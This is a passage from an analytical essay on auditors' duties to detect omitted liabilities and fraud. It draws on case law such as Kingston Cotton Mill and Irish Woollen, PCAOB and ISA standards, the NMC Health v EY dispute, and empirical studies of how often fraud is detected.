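*United States v. Simon* (1969) is the best-known authority for that view. The president of Continental Vending had borrowed about $3.5 million from the company through an affiliate. The auditors learned that the affiliate couldn't repay Continental and that the security for the debt was mostly Continental's own shares and bonds. The notes to the accounts mentioned a debt from the affiliate, secured by marketable securities, but did not disclose that the president had the money or that most of the securities were Continental's own. Eight expert accountants testified that professional standards did not require more disclosure. A jury still convicted three of the auditors, and a federal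 appeals court upheld the convictions. The court held that following professional standards was persuasive evidence of good faith, but not conclusive.

This decision is narrower than it first appears, because the experts could not point to a specific rule that allowed the omission, only to their general view of what an honest auditor might do. The auditors also knew that the president was using the company's money for himself. By contrast, a retailer that kept an operating lease off its balance sheet in 2018 was following a specific rule, and nobody would have inferred dishonesty from that.

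Current US standards tie fairness closely to the rules. The PCAOB requires auditors, under AS 2810 and AS 1000, to judge whether the accounts present fairly "in conformity with the applicable financial reporting framework". An earlier standard, AS 2815, explained that without the framework auditors would have no uniform basis for judging fairness. But SEC rules also require companies to include any further material information needed to keep the required statements from being misleading.

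IFRS leaves more room. Under IAS 1, a company must add disclosures if following the specific rules wouldn't be enough for readers to understand a transaction. In "extremely rare" cases, where following a rule would be so misleading that it defeated the purpose of the accounts, the company must depart from the rule and explain why, unless its regulator forbids this. (These provisions move to IAS 8 for financial years that begin in 2027.)

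How much the duty achieves depends on what the specific rules already cover. Ernst & Young could have asked Lehman to add a sentence to its notes saying that it had agreed to buy back $50 billion of bonds within days. No rule prevented this disclosure, and it would have defeated the purpose of the transactions. It remains unclear whether Ernst & Young had to insist on the disclosure, because the firm settled the main lawsuits over its audits before any trial. It would be much harder for an auditor to demand that the pump company disclose its patent problem, because ASC 450 deals specifically with unasserted claims and the disclosure would invite the lawsuit.

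The auditor also has to know about the omission. The auditors in *Simon* knew where the money had gone, but an auditor who has never heard of the valve can't judge whether leaving it out is fair.

### Illegal acts

A company can owe fines or damages for breaking any law that applies to it. For a large manufacturer, that includes laws on tax, pensions, pollution, workplace safety, privacy and bribery in every country where it operates. An auditor can't check compliance with all of them, so the PCAOB's AS 2405 limits how far the auditor must search for violations.

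The PCAOB's *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024) summarises how the standard divides illegal acts into two groups. Some directly affect the figures. If a company claims a tax deduction it isn't entitled to, its tax expense is wrong straight away. The auditor has the same responsibility for finding these misstatements as for finding those caused by error or fraud. Other illegal acts relate more to how the company operates. If a factory pours solvent into a river, the accounts may not change until a regulator imposes a fine. The auditor has to be aware that violations of this kind may have occurred, but has to investigate only if specific information about one turns up.

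The duty becomes much stronger once the auditor has that information. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, the auditor must determine whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred, even if it seems immaterial. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must make sure the board's audit committee knows about it. If the effect on the accounts is material and management does nothing, the matter can go to the full board and then to the SEC. An auditor therefore has to follow up a strange invoice for removing waste at night if they come across it, but has no duty to look for it.

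AS 2405 has changed little since 1988. In June 2023 the PCAOB's *Noncompliance with Laws and Regulations* (2023) proposed to replace it. The proposal would have required auditors to identify the laws whose violation could reasonably have a material effect on the accounts, then assess the risk of misstatement from breaking those laws and look for information suggesting that the company had broken them. The PCAOB's *A Return to Roots*, a statement supporting the proposal, called the split between direct and indirect effects "outdated and hard-to-justify".

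Investors have good reason to agree, since a fine for pollution costs them as much as a fine for tax evasion. Another supporting statement, the PCAOB's *Statement on Proposed New Standard Regarding Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations*, gave the example of Wells Fargo, which had just agreed to pay investors $1 billion to settle claims that it had misled them about its compliance with regulators' orders.

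Audit firms objected mainly to the scope. RSM argued in *PCAOB Rulemaking Docket Matter No. 051* that the work would extend beyond an audit of financial statements to environmental, privacy and operational matters. It also pointed out that auditors would have to consider whether *each* law could have a material effect. The law firm Sidley (2023) warned that companies' managers, compliance staff and lawyers would have to give auditors far more information than in a traditional audit, including some only indirectly connected to the accounts. The lawyers' disclosures could reopen the confidentiality problem that the 1975 policy was meant to settle.

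RSM's point about *each* law is strong. The proposal was supposed to focus the auditor on the laws that matter, but the auditor would have to go through all of them to identify those. Still, an auditor can tell that waste rules are important to a chemical company without a complete list of laws. The international standard, ISA 250, already takes a middle course. For legal requirements that may be fundamental to the business, such as the terms of an operating licence, the auditor must ask management whether the company complies and inspect its correspondence with the relevant authorities. These steps wouldn't uncover every violation, but an auditor can finish them.

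The PCAOB set the proposal aside in November 2024 (Ho, 2024, *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*). In June 2026 it asked the public whether it should take up the subject again, and said it would reconsider the earlier comments and look at what other standard-setters require (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*). Audit firms had criticised the 2023 version, but the Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026), sent on their behalf in August, recommended making noncompliance and fraud a priority. The firms may expect a narrower rule this time.

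Bramwell (2026) reported in *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking* that the PCAOB updated its agendas around the start of October. The board's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, which has entries up to November 2, 2026, lists only one recently completed project, a set of amendments on audit firms' quality control. Auditors of US public companies therefore still follow AS 2405 and still have no general duty to search for violations that affect the accounts only indirectly.

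## Liabilities that management hides

A debt that an executive hides is harder for an auditor to find than one that a clerk forgets to record. The executive can remove evidence that the clerk would have left in place, and she usually has a fair idea of where the auditor will look.

Suppose the wholesaler's finance director is hiding the £2 million private loan because recording it would break a condition of the company's bank loan. She has the money paid into an account that isn't on the list she gives the auditor. She also leaves the lender off the list of parties to contact, so the auditor never writes to him. She keeps the loan agreement at home. When the auditor asks about a £30,000 fee that the company paid the lender, she produces a forged invoice for consultancy work, and she then signs the representation letter.

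In the earlier formula, the auditor had about a 60% chance of finding a debt that someone had honestly overlooked. Someone hiding a debt can lower all three of the chances behind that figure: that the debt left a trace, that the auditor selects the trace and that the auditor recognises it. If these fall to 30%, 40% and 50%, the overall chance is 6%. Testing every transaction would raise it only to 15%, because the finance director would already have removed traces of the debt from the records.

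### The duty to look for fraud

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US standard on fraud, the auditor must obtain reasonable assurance that neither error nor fraud has left a material misstatement in the accounts. The required assurance is no lower for a debt that management hid than for one that a clerk forgot. Fraud here means an intentional act that results in a material misstatement, including deliberately leaving out transactions. The auditor doesn't decide whether anyone broke the law. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources*, a guide to its requirements, likewise describes the duty as covering fraud that leads to material "omissions from" the statements.

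Auditors have to keep in mind that fraud is possible, regardless of their past experience with the company or any belief in management's honesty. An auditor who has worked well with the same finance director for ten years must still ask her for proof, but shouldn't assume that she is dishonest.

Every fraud risk counts as a significant risk. The PCAOB suggests visiting sites unannounced, phoning major suppliers as well as writing to them, and addressing confirmation requests to a specific person at the other company. These steps make it harder for an executive to prepare. If she has arranged for a friendly sales representative to answer the auditor's letter, a request to the supplier's credit department may produce a different figure.

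The auditor must also check for *management override*, in which executives bypass controls that otherwise work well. These checks include examining journal entries, which are direct adjustments to the ledger. An entry on December 31 that moves £2 million from loans to sales would remove a debt from the accounts and add revenue.

The PCAOB acknowledges limits on auditors' ability to detect fraud. Auditors rarely authenticate documents, and they are neither trained nor expected to be experts in doing so. If several people collude, even an auditor who has done everything properly may be persuaded by false evidence, such as a confirmation from an outsider who is part of the scheme. Warning signs are also ambiguous. A missing contract might point to fraud, or someone might have misfiled it.

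For years, some auditors treated these limits almost as part of their job description. The chief executive of Grant Thornton's UK firm said in 2019 that auditors are "not set up to look for fraud". The Tax Research UK blog post *Grant Thornton dug themselves a great big pit yesterday and jumped right* (2019) replied by quoting ISA 240, the international fraud standard, which already required auditors to obtain reasonable assurance about fraud. The post was right about the standard, though the chief executive may have accurately described what auditors did in practice.

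A revised ISA 240 applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so it first covers the 2027 accounts of companies that report by calendar year. The IAASB's July 2025 fact sheet, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, summarises the changes. The board moved the auditor's responsibilities to the front of the standard, ahead of management's, and separated them from the passage on the limits of an audit. It also clarified that those limits don't reduce the auditor's responsibilities or justify accepting weak evidence.

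Several changes affect what auditors do:

- They must learn how the company's whistleblower programme works.
- If they find or suspect fraud, they must understand it well enough to judge its effect on the audit, unless it is clearly inconsequential.
- Before finishing, they must reconsider whether they assessed the fraud risks correctly and gathered enough evidence.
- For listed companies, they face stronger requirements to discuss fraud in the published audit report.

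The whistleblower requirement may help most with omissions. An auditor checking paperwork might accept a forged invoice, but the accounts clerk told to enter it may have complained to somebody. The rest of the revision doesn't fix the basic problem, because the level of assurance is the same and auditors still have no legal power of search.

### Related parties that management hasn't named

Hidden debts often involve related parties, since a director who wants to take money out of a company usually needs another person or company to receive it. Guarantees are especially easy to hide because there may be no payment for the auditor to notice. If the wholesaler guarantees a £5 million loan to a property firm owned by the finance director's husband, the wholesaler pays nothing unless the firm defaults.

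The PCAOB's *AS 2410* sets out how auditors of US public companies should deal with this. They first ask management who the related parties are, who owns them, what business the company did with them and why. They put similar questions to others who might know, such as internal auditors, the company's lawyers, the head of human resources and the staff who process the transactions. They also ask the audit committee whether any member is worried about these relationships.

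The auditor has to test whether management's list is complete, and checking that the company has a sensible process for drawing it up isn't enough. The auditor must read the minutes of shareholders', directors' and committee meetings, and the PCAOB gives examples of other records and transactions that might reveal a missing name. The table applies some of these examples to the wholesaler.

| What the auditor might come across | What it could mean |
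|---|---|
| A loan with no interest and no repayment date | The lender may be an owner or a director |
| A guarantee unrelated to the wholesaler's normal business | The wholesaler may be backing a director's private debts |
| A law firm's bill for advice on a company that isn't on the list | The wholesaler may control that company or have an interest in it |
| The finance director's expense claim for a trip to a property firm | She may have a role in the firm |
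| A sale just before year-end that the parties reverse just after it | The buyer may be helping the wholesaler improve its accounts |

Records such as expense claims are a reciprocal population for the list of related parties, meaning that auditors can search them for parties the list omits, much as they search later payments for liabilities the ledger omits. An executive who removes a guarantee from the contracts file may forget that she claimed the train fare for a related trip.

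If the auditor finds a sign of an undisclosed related party, the auditor has to look beyond what management says, perhaps by checking a public register of company owners. If the relationship is real, the auditor asks management about it and about any other dealings with the same party, works out why nobody disclosed it, warns the rest of the audit team and considers whether to search for more. The omission may be innocent, such as a director forgetting about a cousin's firm, but if it looks like fraud, the auditor's duties to report illegal acts under Section 10A also apply.

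An obvious weakness of the procedure is that most of the suggested records belong to the company. A director who holds shares in a friend's name, pays for her own train tickets and keeps the guarantee in a bank vault abroad leaves the auditor very little to find.

### Kingston Cotton Mill: the watchdog

Courts have been deciding how suspicious an auditor should be since the 1890s. In the first edition of his textbook *Auditing* (1892), Dicksee noted that accountants disagreed about their responsibilities, partly because there were so few legal decisions (Chandler, 1996, *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities*). Two English Court of Appeal decisions, *London and General Bank* (1895) and *Kingston Cotton Mill* (1896), then seemed to settle the matter. In the first, an auditor had warned the directors about the bank's condition but signed a balance sheet that hid it from shareholders, and the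 court held him liable for a dividend the bank couldn't afford.

*Accountants' Legal Responsibility* (Levy, 1954) reprints the judgments. The mill's manager exaggerated its year-end stock of cotton and yarn from 1890 to 1893, which made a struggling company look prosperous. The auditors took the stock's value from a journal he had signed, and the balance sheet stated that the figure came from him. The company paid dividends out of profits it hadn't made.

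The auditors could have caught him with arithmetic. Suppose a mill starts the year with 100,000 pounds of cotton and yarn, buys 500,000 pounds of cotton, loses 100,000 pounds as waste and sells 420,000 pounds of yarn. It should have 80,000 pounds left:

100,000 + 500,000 − 100,000 − 420,000 = 80,000

If the manager certifies 150,000, something is wrong. The Kingston auditors had the purchase and sales records but never compared them with the manager's figure. The trial judge thought they should have, and ordered them to repay the dividends.

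The Court of Appeal overturned the order. Lord Justice Lindley accepted that the comparison would have exposed the fraud, but nobody had thought of comparing the books that way before suspicion arose. The manager was competent and trusted by everyone, and he had no apparent conflict between his interest and his duty. Lindley said a cashier accounting for his own cash would be different. Lord Justice Lopes said that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", a line auditors still quote. Auditors who took reasonable care could rely on trusted employees as long as nothing looked suspicious.

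Lord Justice Kay pointed out that the auditors would have used a book of suppliers' invoices to work out how much cotton the mill had bought, and that some invoices might have been missing from it. This is a familiar problem in testing completeness.

*Kingston* is a weaker authority on hidden debts than its fame suggests, because it concerned cotton that didn't exist, and so the auditors had a figure they could question. Its standard is also out of date, since the profession's later guidelines require more of auditors than the court did, as the Irish law firm McGarr Solicitors points out. An auditor today would have trouble defending a decision to accept a manager's signature as the only evidence for a large stock figure.

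### Irish Woollen: when the watchdog should bark

The Irish Court of Appeal's decision in *Irish Woollen Co. v. Tyson* (1900) is closer to the problem of hidden liabilities. Between 1888 and 1895, the company presented nine balance sheets to its shareholders, each showing a healthy profit, and its dividend never fell below 5%. When it collapsed, its liquidator found that all its capital was gone.

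The company had been hiding what it owed its suppliers. Somebody suppressed invoices altogether or entered them in the ledger only after the accounts were finished, which the court called "carrying over". By the end of 1894 the amount held back had reached £4,095. The purpose was to make the company look successful, and nobody seems to have pocketed any money from this part of the fraud.

The auditor, Mr Kevans, had left most of the work to his assistants. They could have found the missing debts by comparing suppliers' statements with the ledger, which is now a routine test. But nearly all the accountants who gave evidence said that auditors never did this unless something had made them suspicious, and Lord Justice Holmes wasn't willing to call skipping it negligent in an ordinary audit.

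Kevans lost for other reasons. Since 1891 the company had paid him a higher fee to check its books every month, and a real monthly check would have revealed the late entries. Holmes also thought that a careful auditor would have noticed them even without monthly checks, because each entry had either a true date that showed it was late or a false date that didn't match the invoice.

Lord Justice Fitzgibbon examined the account of one supplier, Hill & Sons. After the company had totalled its books for 1893, somebody added nearly £700 of purchases to the account, some dated as far back as November 3. He could hardly imagine clearer grounds for suspicion. An auditor who noticed these entries would have asked for the suppliers' statements, which would also have revealed the suppressed invoices. Taking up Lopes's phrase, he asked, "was not the watch-dog bound to bark?" The court held Kevans liable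 for losses from the understated debts since January 1892 and left the amount to be decided later.

The two cases are more consistent than their results suggest. In both, the judges first asked whether an auditor exercising ordinary care would have seen something suspicious, and only then whether the auditor should have followed it up. An auditor may therefore escape liability when debts are hidden well enough to raise no suspicion. Kevans was liable because the people hiding the invoices eventually put many of them in the ledger. If they had destroyed every invoice and kept the ledger tidy, he might have escaped liability under the auditing practice of the time, even though the shareholders would have been just as badly misled. The gap is smaller now that auditors are expected to search outside the ledger without waiting for a suspicion, but people who hide debts thoroughly can still benefit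 from it.

### NMC Health

NMC Health ran hospitals and clinics, mainly in the United Arab Emirates. It listed its shares in London in 2012 and joined the FTSE 100 index of the largest listed companies in 2017. Ernst & Young's UK firm (EY) audited its group accounts for 2012 to 2018 and gave an unqualified opinion every year.

In December 2019 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, published a report expressing "serious doubts" about NMC's assets, cash, profits and debts, according to Compliance Week. NMC's shares lost almost a third of their value in a day. NMC then disclosed more than $4 billion of hidden debt, according to The National's *NMC Health withdraws £2bn UK lawsuit against EY* (2026). Accountancy Today (2020) gave $6.6 billion, which appears to be NMC's total debt. The company went into administration, a form of insolvency, on April 9, 2020. The administrators,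 from Alvarez & Marsal, sued EY on its behalf.

Nobody at the trial disputed that a huge fraud had taken place. The administrators alleged that NMC's main shareholders and senior officers had diverted about $1.96 billion, net, to those shareholders and their related parties. That figure comes from the company's written claim, as described in *NMC Health Plc (in administration) v Ernst & Young LLP* (2025), a preliminary High Court ruling on the confidentiality of documents. In that ruling, the judge made no finding on the fraud or on EY's work. NMC's founder, one of those shareholders, had blamed a small group of current and former executives in 2020.

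The case against EY centred on the *general ledger*, the company's main record of its transactions. The administrators said the hidden borrowing was in NMC's ledgers, on a computer system called FAS, but not in the published accounts. Tahir's *Auditor EY sued for $2.6 billion in damages by UAE's NMC Health* reports that they told the court NMC's staff had warned EY away from FAS by claiming it might crash, and that EY had "supinely accepted" this. They argued that EY could have ended the fraud quickly by demanding the ledgers and refusing a clean opinion without them. Their barrister said seven wrong opinions in a row were hard to explain away.

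The administrators alleged that EY's auditors could view journal entries only on a device that NMC's employees controlled, the International Accounting Bulletin reported, and that one of the lead auditors wrote an email in 2018 doubting the company's technical excuses. They also alleged that EY failed to control its communications with NMC's banks, so that executives could alter documents before EY relied on them. This would have undermined any bank confirmations. The administrators also accused EY of misleading the regulator about how much access it had been given.

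EY denied negligence. It argued that the fraud was so widespread within the company that everyone it might realistically have asked about the finances was helping to deceive it. In a statement quoted in City AM's *EY accused of missing ‘red flag’ in NMC collapse*, the firm said the trial evidence had shown a sophisticated fraud involving more than eighty key people, including directors, who had designed it to get around the audit.

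EY also pointed to EY Middle East, a separate legal entity in the same network, which had done much of the audit fieldwork. EY said its own role was to plan, supervise and review that work. One of NMC's independent directors had previously run EY's operations in the Emirates, and EY's barrister called him a fraudster who had deflected investigations. The director denied wrongdoing.

Even if eighty people lied to EY, it may still have been careless in accepting that it couldn't see the ledger. If the administrators' version is right, the lie about FAS was a warning, because a company that can't show its auditor the ledger without crashing the system has a serious problem even if everyone is honest. EY's best reply is that the ledger might not have helped. The administrators themselves alleged that the fraudsters manipulated FAS, and people willing to forge bank documents could have forged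 a ledger too.

### The settlement and the unanswered questions

The trial began on May 19, 2025, and ended that October. NMC withdrew the claim before the judge gave her decision, as a court order dated January 29, 2026, showed. The administrators said they had resolved the claim without admission of liability. The terms were confidential, but a progress report that the administrators later had to file listed £105.5 million from the settlement of legal claims. People familiar with the matter confirmed that this was EY's payment, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays Over £100 Million to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim* (2026).

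NMC had sought £1.94 billion plus interest, largely over undisclosed guarantees, so it recovered about 5% of its claim. Bubb Humfryes (2026), in *NMC Health v EY*, found in the same filing that about £48 million went to repay the outside investors who had funded the lawsuit, £22 million went to their return, and £6.45 million went to success-related fees. That leaves roughly £29 million for NMC's creditors, minus any legal costs the investors hadn't covered.

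Bubb Humfryes, a lawyer whose analysis is sympathetic to auditors, infers from the settlement that both sides thought EY's arguments had serious merit. That may be true, but a settlement is poor evidence of who was right. The administrators would have lost a lot of money if the judge had ruled against them. Even if they had proved negligence, they could have recovered little if she thought a better audit wouldn't have prevented the losses.

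Bubb Humfryes lists four questions that a judgment might have answered.

**How sophisticated must a fraud be to excuse an auditor for missing it?** The administrators called this "not a particularly exotic" accounting fraud, while EY called it complex and coordinated. Both descriptions could be fair, because hiding loans is a simple idea but it is hard to keep eighty people to the same story for seven years.

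EY's UK firm signed the group audit opinion but relied on people in another country for much of the testing. If the London team reviews only summaries of their work, it may never learn that the local team hasn't seen the ledger.

**How much should damages fall because of the client's own fault?** A New York court took an extreme view in *Craig v. Anyon* (1925), which Levy also reprints. An employee had defrauded a brokerage of more than $1.2 million over nearly five years, and a jury found the auditors negligent. The brokerage recovered only the $2,000 it had paid for the audits, largely because it had left the employee unsupervised. At NMC, the people accused of the fraud ran the company. Counting management's fraud against the company would reduce an auditor's liability most where management was most corrupt.

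An auditor who finds a hidden debt tells the board, but if the important directors already know about the debt, they might ignore the warning. The administrators argued that EY could then have refused to sign, and that a FTSE 100 company without a clean audit opinion would have alarmed its lenders within days.

### The regulator's investigation

On April 15, 2020, the Financial Reporting Council opened an investigation that covers only the 2018 audit of NMC Health (*Investigation into the audit of NMC Health*, 2020), so even a highly critical finding wouldn't establish what happened in the other six years.

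During the trial, the administrators' lawyers quoted from a provisional 563-page report by the regulator. According to Scottish Financial News' *Regulator found ‘extremely serious’ failings in EY’s NMC audit*, the regulator said that EY's procedures were inadequate and that it had not shown enough scepticism. The regulator also said that EY had not properly questioned why NMC denied it the ledger, and had overlooked a "very significant inconsistency" between the debts NMC reported and a creditor's statement. In *Irish Woollen*, too, a creditor's statement would have revealed the fraud.

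The regulator's draft is the closest thing to an independent view of the audit, and it is much more damaging to EY than the settlement. But the regulator could change its mind after hearing EY's response, and one side in a lawsuit chose the quotations. City AM reported in October 2025 that the investigation was still open and the regulator had published no findings.

The Financial Reporting Council's *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) lists the cases that ended in sanctions in the year to March 31, 2026, and EY's audit of NMC isn't among them. The regulator also closed three audit investigations that year without taking action, so EY's absence from the list doesn't prove that its investigation is still open. But given what the draft contained, it would be surprising if the regulator had closed the case without action. More than six years after the investigation began, investors still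 have no published finding on whether EY's 2018 audit met the required standard.

### Should auditors have a stricter duty?

Neither investors nor lenders can inspect a company's ledger. Bubb Humfryes argues that NMC's banks were better placed than EY to investigate the company before they lent to it, and that it would be odd for EY to compensate them. The argument has some merit, because a bank lending hundreds of millions can ask for almost anything. But each bank knows only about its own loan. If ten banks each lend $400 million and each believes it is one of three lenders, none can discover the missing $2.8 billion from its own files. The banks expect to find the total in the audited accounts.

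Talking about limits can also become an excuse. In the 2022 statement *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the SEC's acting chief accountant warned that the wrong attitude to this responsibility could weaken auditors' scepticism and make them less likely to find fraud. An auditor who believes that fraud is somebody else's job may well accept the claim that the computer will crash.

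The counterargument is that an audit isn't a forensic investigation. Forensic accountants usually start with a suspicion. They may copy hard drives, interview staff one at a time and have experts examine signatures, and they can spend months on a single set of transactions. An auditor has to reach an opinion on the whole company every year, and most companies aren't hiding billions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five of 1,000 listed companies have large hidden debts, and that forensic work would add £3 million to each audit. The total cost would be £3 billion a year, or £600 million for each fraud if the auditors found all five. If they found only half, it would be £1.2 billion for each fraud found. That might be worth paying to stop another fraud as large as NMC's, but not to stop one of £50 million. Honest companies would pay almost all of the total, and auditors would treat their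 staff as suspects for weeks.

Muddy Waters, however, raised its doubts without any access to NMC's internal records. This suggests that an auditor could have become suspicious with little work, just by asking whether the published figures made sense. But a short-seller can choose which companies to study and can profit from a strong suspicion, while an auditor can't limit its work to clients that look odd and needs evidence before accusing one.

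NMC is therefore a weaker argument for a new duty than it first appears. If the administrators were right, EY failed to follow the existing rules on what to do when management withholds records, and following those rules takes no forensic skill. If EY was right, and eighty people would have kept deceiving it whatever it asked for, then even a much stricter duty might only have led them to forge documents more carefully.

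A narrower, more useful reform would require auditors to obtain a complete copy of the general ledger themselves, reconcile it to the published accounts and to statements sent directly by the banks, and say in their report if they couldn't. A dishonest company could still supply a false ledger, but it would have to invent one that agreed with the banks' records of every payment and keep it consistent through later years' audits.

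## Evidence on how often omissions escape auditors

Researchers can count only the omissions that an auditor missed and somebody else found later, so neither one case like NMC Health nor a count of all known cases gives a reliable rate at which omissions escape auditors. If the auditor finds the roofer's missing bill in February, the company records it before publishing its accounts, and there is no omission to count. If nobody ever finds the bill, the published accounts are wrong but researchers have no way to know.

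Suppose 1,000 companies leave a material debt out of their draft accounts. Auditors find 700 of these debts before publication and miss the other 30%. Of the 300 they miss, 100 come to light later and 200 never do. But a researcher who studies the 100 known cases will find that the auditor failed in every one, and won't know that another 200 companies published misleading accounts.

Known cases also give a poor idea of how often companies use each method. An invented sale leaves an entry that someone can question years later, while a hidden debt may leave nothing. If 100 companies invent sales and 100 hide debts, and 60 of the first group but only 20 of the second are caught, hidden debts will make up a quarter of the known cases but half of all cases.

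### US fraud cases from 1998 to 2007

Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, studied 347 US public companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud in enforcement releases issued from 1998 to 2007. COSO, a group of five accounting and auditing bodies, sponsored the work. Improper revenue featured in 61% of the cases and overstated assets in 51%, but understated expenses or liabilities in only 18%. (Some companies did more than one of these things.)

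The figures may understate how often fraud involves leaving something out, even though few companies that commit fraud appear to do it by hiding what they owe. Some of the "overstated assets" were really missing expenses, because a company that records a $10 million repair bill as new equipment has kept the cost out of its profit figure. Beasley and colleagues also excluded companies that had broken a law, such as a pollution rule, if the only effect on the accounts was a possible contingent liability. They acknowledged that the SEC has limited resources and may concentrate on cases it expects to win.

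Cases about omissions may be harder to win, because the anti-fraud laws in the study's cases generally require an intent to deceive. An executive can plausibly say that she forgot about a bill, but not that she forgot inventing a customer.

Hamilton (2020), in *Error or Fraud?*, reported experiments with 58 corporate managers and 215 auditors. The managers chose to leave a transaction out of the accounts rather than record it wrongly. They also preferred leaving critical information out of a supporting document to putting misleading information in. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, they believed an omission would look less deliberate. As they expected, the auditors were less sceptical of an omitted transaction than of a misrecorded one.

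The auditors in the experiment judged misstatements that someone had already identified, so the results don't show whether they would have noticed the omissions. But their reaction could affect what they find later. An auditor who attributes a missing bill to carelessness has less reason to search for others, or to doubt the executive who signed the representation letter. Although people in an experiment don't risk prison, the managers' choices also suggest that the 18% is too low.

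Virtually all of the companies in the COSO study had received an unqualified opinion on their last set of fraudulent accounts. That is close to what one would expect however good auditors are, because a fraud that the auditor catches and corrects before publication is much less likely to become an SEC case. In its releases, the SEC named the auditor in 78 of the 342 cases (23%) in which it named individuals.

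The researchers also compared the fraud companies with similar companies that had no known fraud. Of the fraud companies, 26% changed auditors between their last clean accounts and their last fraudulent ones, compared with 12% of the comparison companies. This difference might help an auditor decide which new clients to worry about, but it can't show that the comparison companies' audits worked, since some of those companies may have hidden debts that nobody found.

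Most of these frauds are also old. Only 61 of the 347 companies issued fraudulent accounts for periods after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law.

### Who finds fraud first

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks its members about cases they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. External auditors first detected 2% of the cases. Tips led to 43%, internal auditors found 15%, and managers reviewing the business found 13%.

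The 2% is the external auditors' share of the frauds that somebody found. It isn't the chance that an audit will find a fraud, though critics of auditors often quote such figures. If an employee reports a theft in June, it counts as found by the employee, even though the auditor might have noticed it the following February.

Most of the cases were also not the sort that auditors look for. About 90% involved the theft or misuse of a company's assets, and only 6% involved fraud in the financial statements, which the ACFE defines to include omissions. The median loss was $104,000, which would usually be immaterial at a large company. When external auditors were the first to find a fraud, the median loss was more than twice the median in cases that began with a tip. External auditors may catch a larger share of the frauds big enough to matter to investors, but the survey doesn't show how large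 that share is.

The ACFE's figures on concealment are more relevant to completeness. Fraudsters deleted or omitted transactions in the accounting system in 12% of cases, destroyed or withheld paper documents in 19%, and created false paper documents in 39%, though one fraudster could do several of these things. So leaving things out was fairly common even among frauds that came to light. Nobody knows how common it was among frauds that went undetected, and the ACFE says the true extent of fraud may never be fully measurable.

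Differences between editions of the ACFE's survey also don't establish that auditors have become much worse. The Journal of Accountancy reported that external audits detected 12% of the cases in the 2006 edition. But some companies in that survey gave more than one method of detection, so the percentages added up to well over 100, and the ACFE didn't include cases from outside the United States until 2010.

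Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. These people often know about a transaction because they took part in it, whereas the auditor has to find a record of it or somebody willing to talk.

### The Arthur Andersen experiment

To estimate how much fraud nobody finds, researchers need a group of companies that suddenly come under much closer examination. The collapse of Arthur Andersen created such a group. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists, investors and short-sellers were also looking for similar frauds.

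Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million of assets. They counted misconduct that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Their calculation is simple:

**share of misconduct normally detected = discovery rate at other companies ÷ discovery rate at former Andersen clients**

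Among Andersen's former clients, 14.4% had to restate their accounts for something worse than a clerical error, compared with about 4.9% of other companies. If both groups had misstated their accounts equally often, and the extra attention exposed every such misstatement at the Andersen clients, then only about a third of them normally come to light.

The researchers used four measures of misconduct. For each measure, they published the total number of cases and the final ratio, which together determine the split between the two groups.

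| What came to light | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Restatement for more than a clerical error | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Investors' lawsuit alleging securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC enforcement release | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

Their best estimate from the first two measures is that 33% of corporate fraud is detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They use "fraud" loosely, since restatements need not involve intent and the lawsuits ended in settlements, not verdicts. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 33% gives an estimated true rate of about 10%. The same calculation for restatements suggests that 41% of large companies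 were misreporting in some way more serious than a clerical error.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that Andersen's clients committed no more fraud than other companies. If they had committed twice as much, the normal detection rate would be about 66% instead of 33%. Dyck and colleagues tested the assumption on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud. Discovery rates in the two groups were also similar from 2004 to 2006, after the scrutiny had faded.

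This is reassuring but not conclusive. Four of the eight measures count misconduct that somebody discovered, so a lax auditor could have kept those counts low. The other four are scores that predict manipulation from a company's published figures and, in some versions, its share price. They may work poorly for hidden debts, because a company that leaves out a large loan can publish figures that look healthy.

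The assumption that the extra scrutiny exposed all the misconduct at Andersen's clients is also doubtful, partly because about a quarter of them kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. This error would make the estimated detection rate too high rather than too low. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the misconduct, the normal detection rate would be about 27%. The researchers therefore treat 33% as an upper limit, which is reasonable as long as Andersen's clients were typical.

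Some of the estimates also rest on few cases. If three of the seven frauds that auditors exposed at Andersen clients had stayed hidden, the estimate in the first row would be 51% instead of 29%. The restatement figure is much more robust because it rests on 168 cases. Still, the headline figure has changed since a 2014 draft, in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales put the share detected at one quarter.

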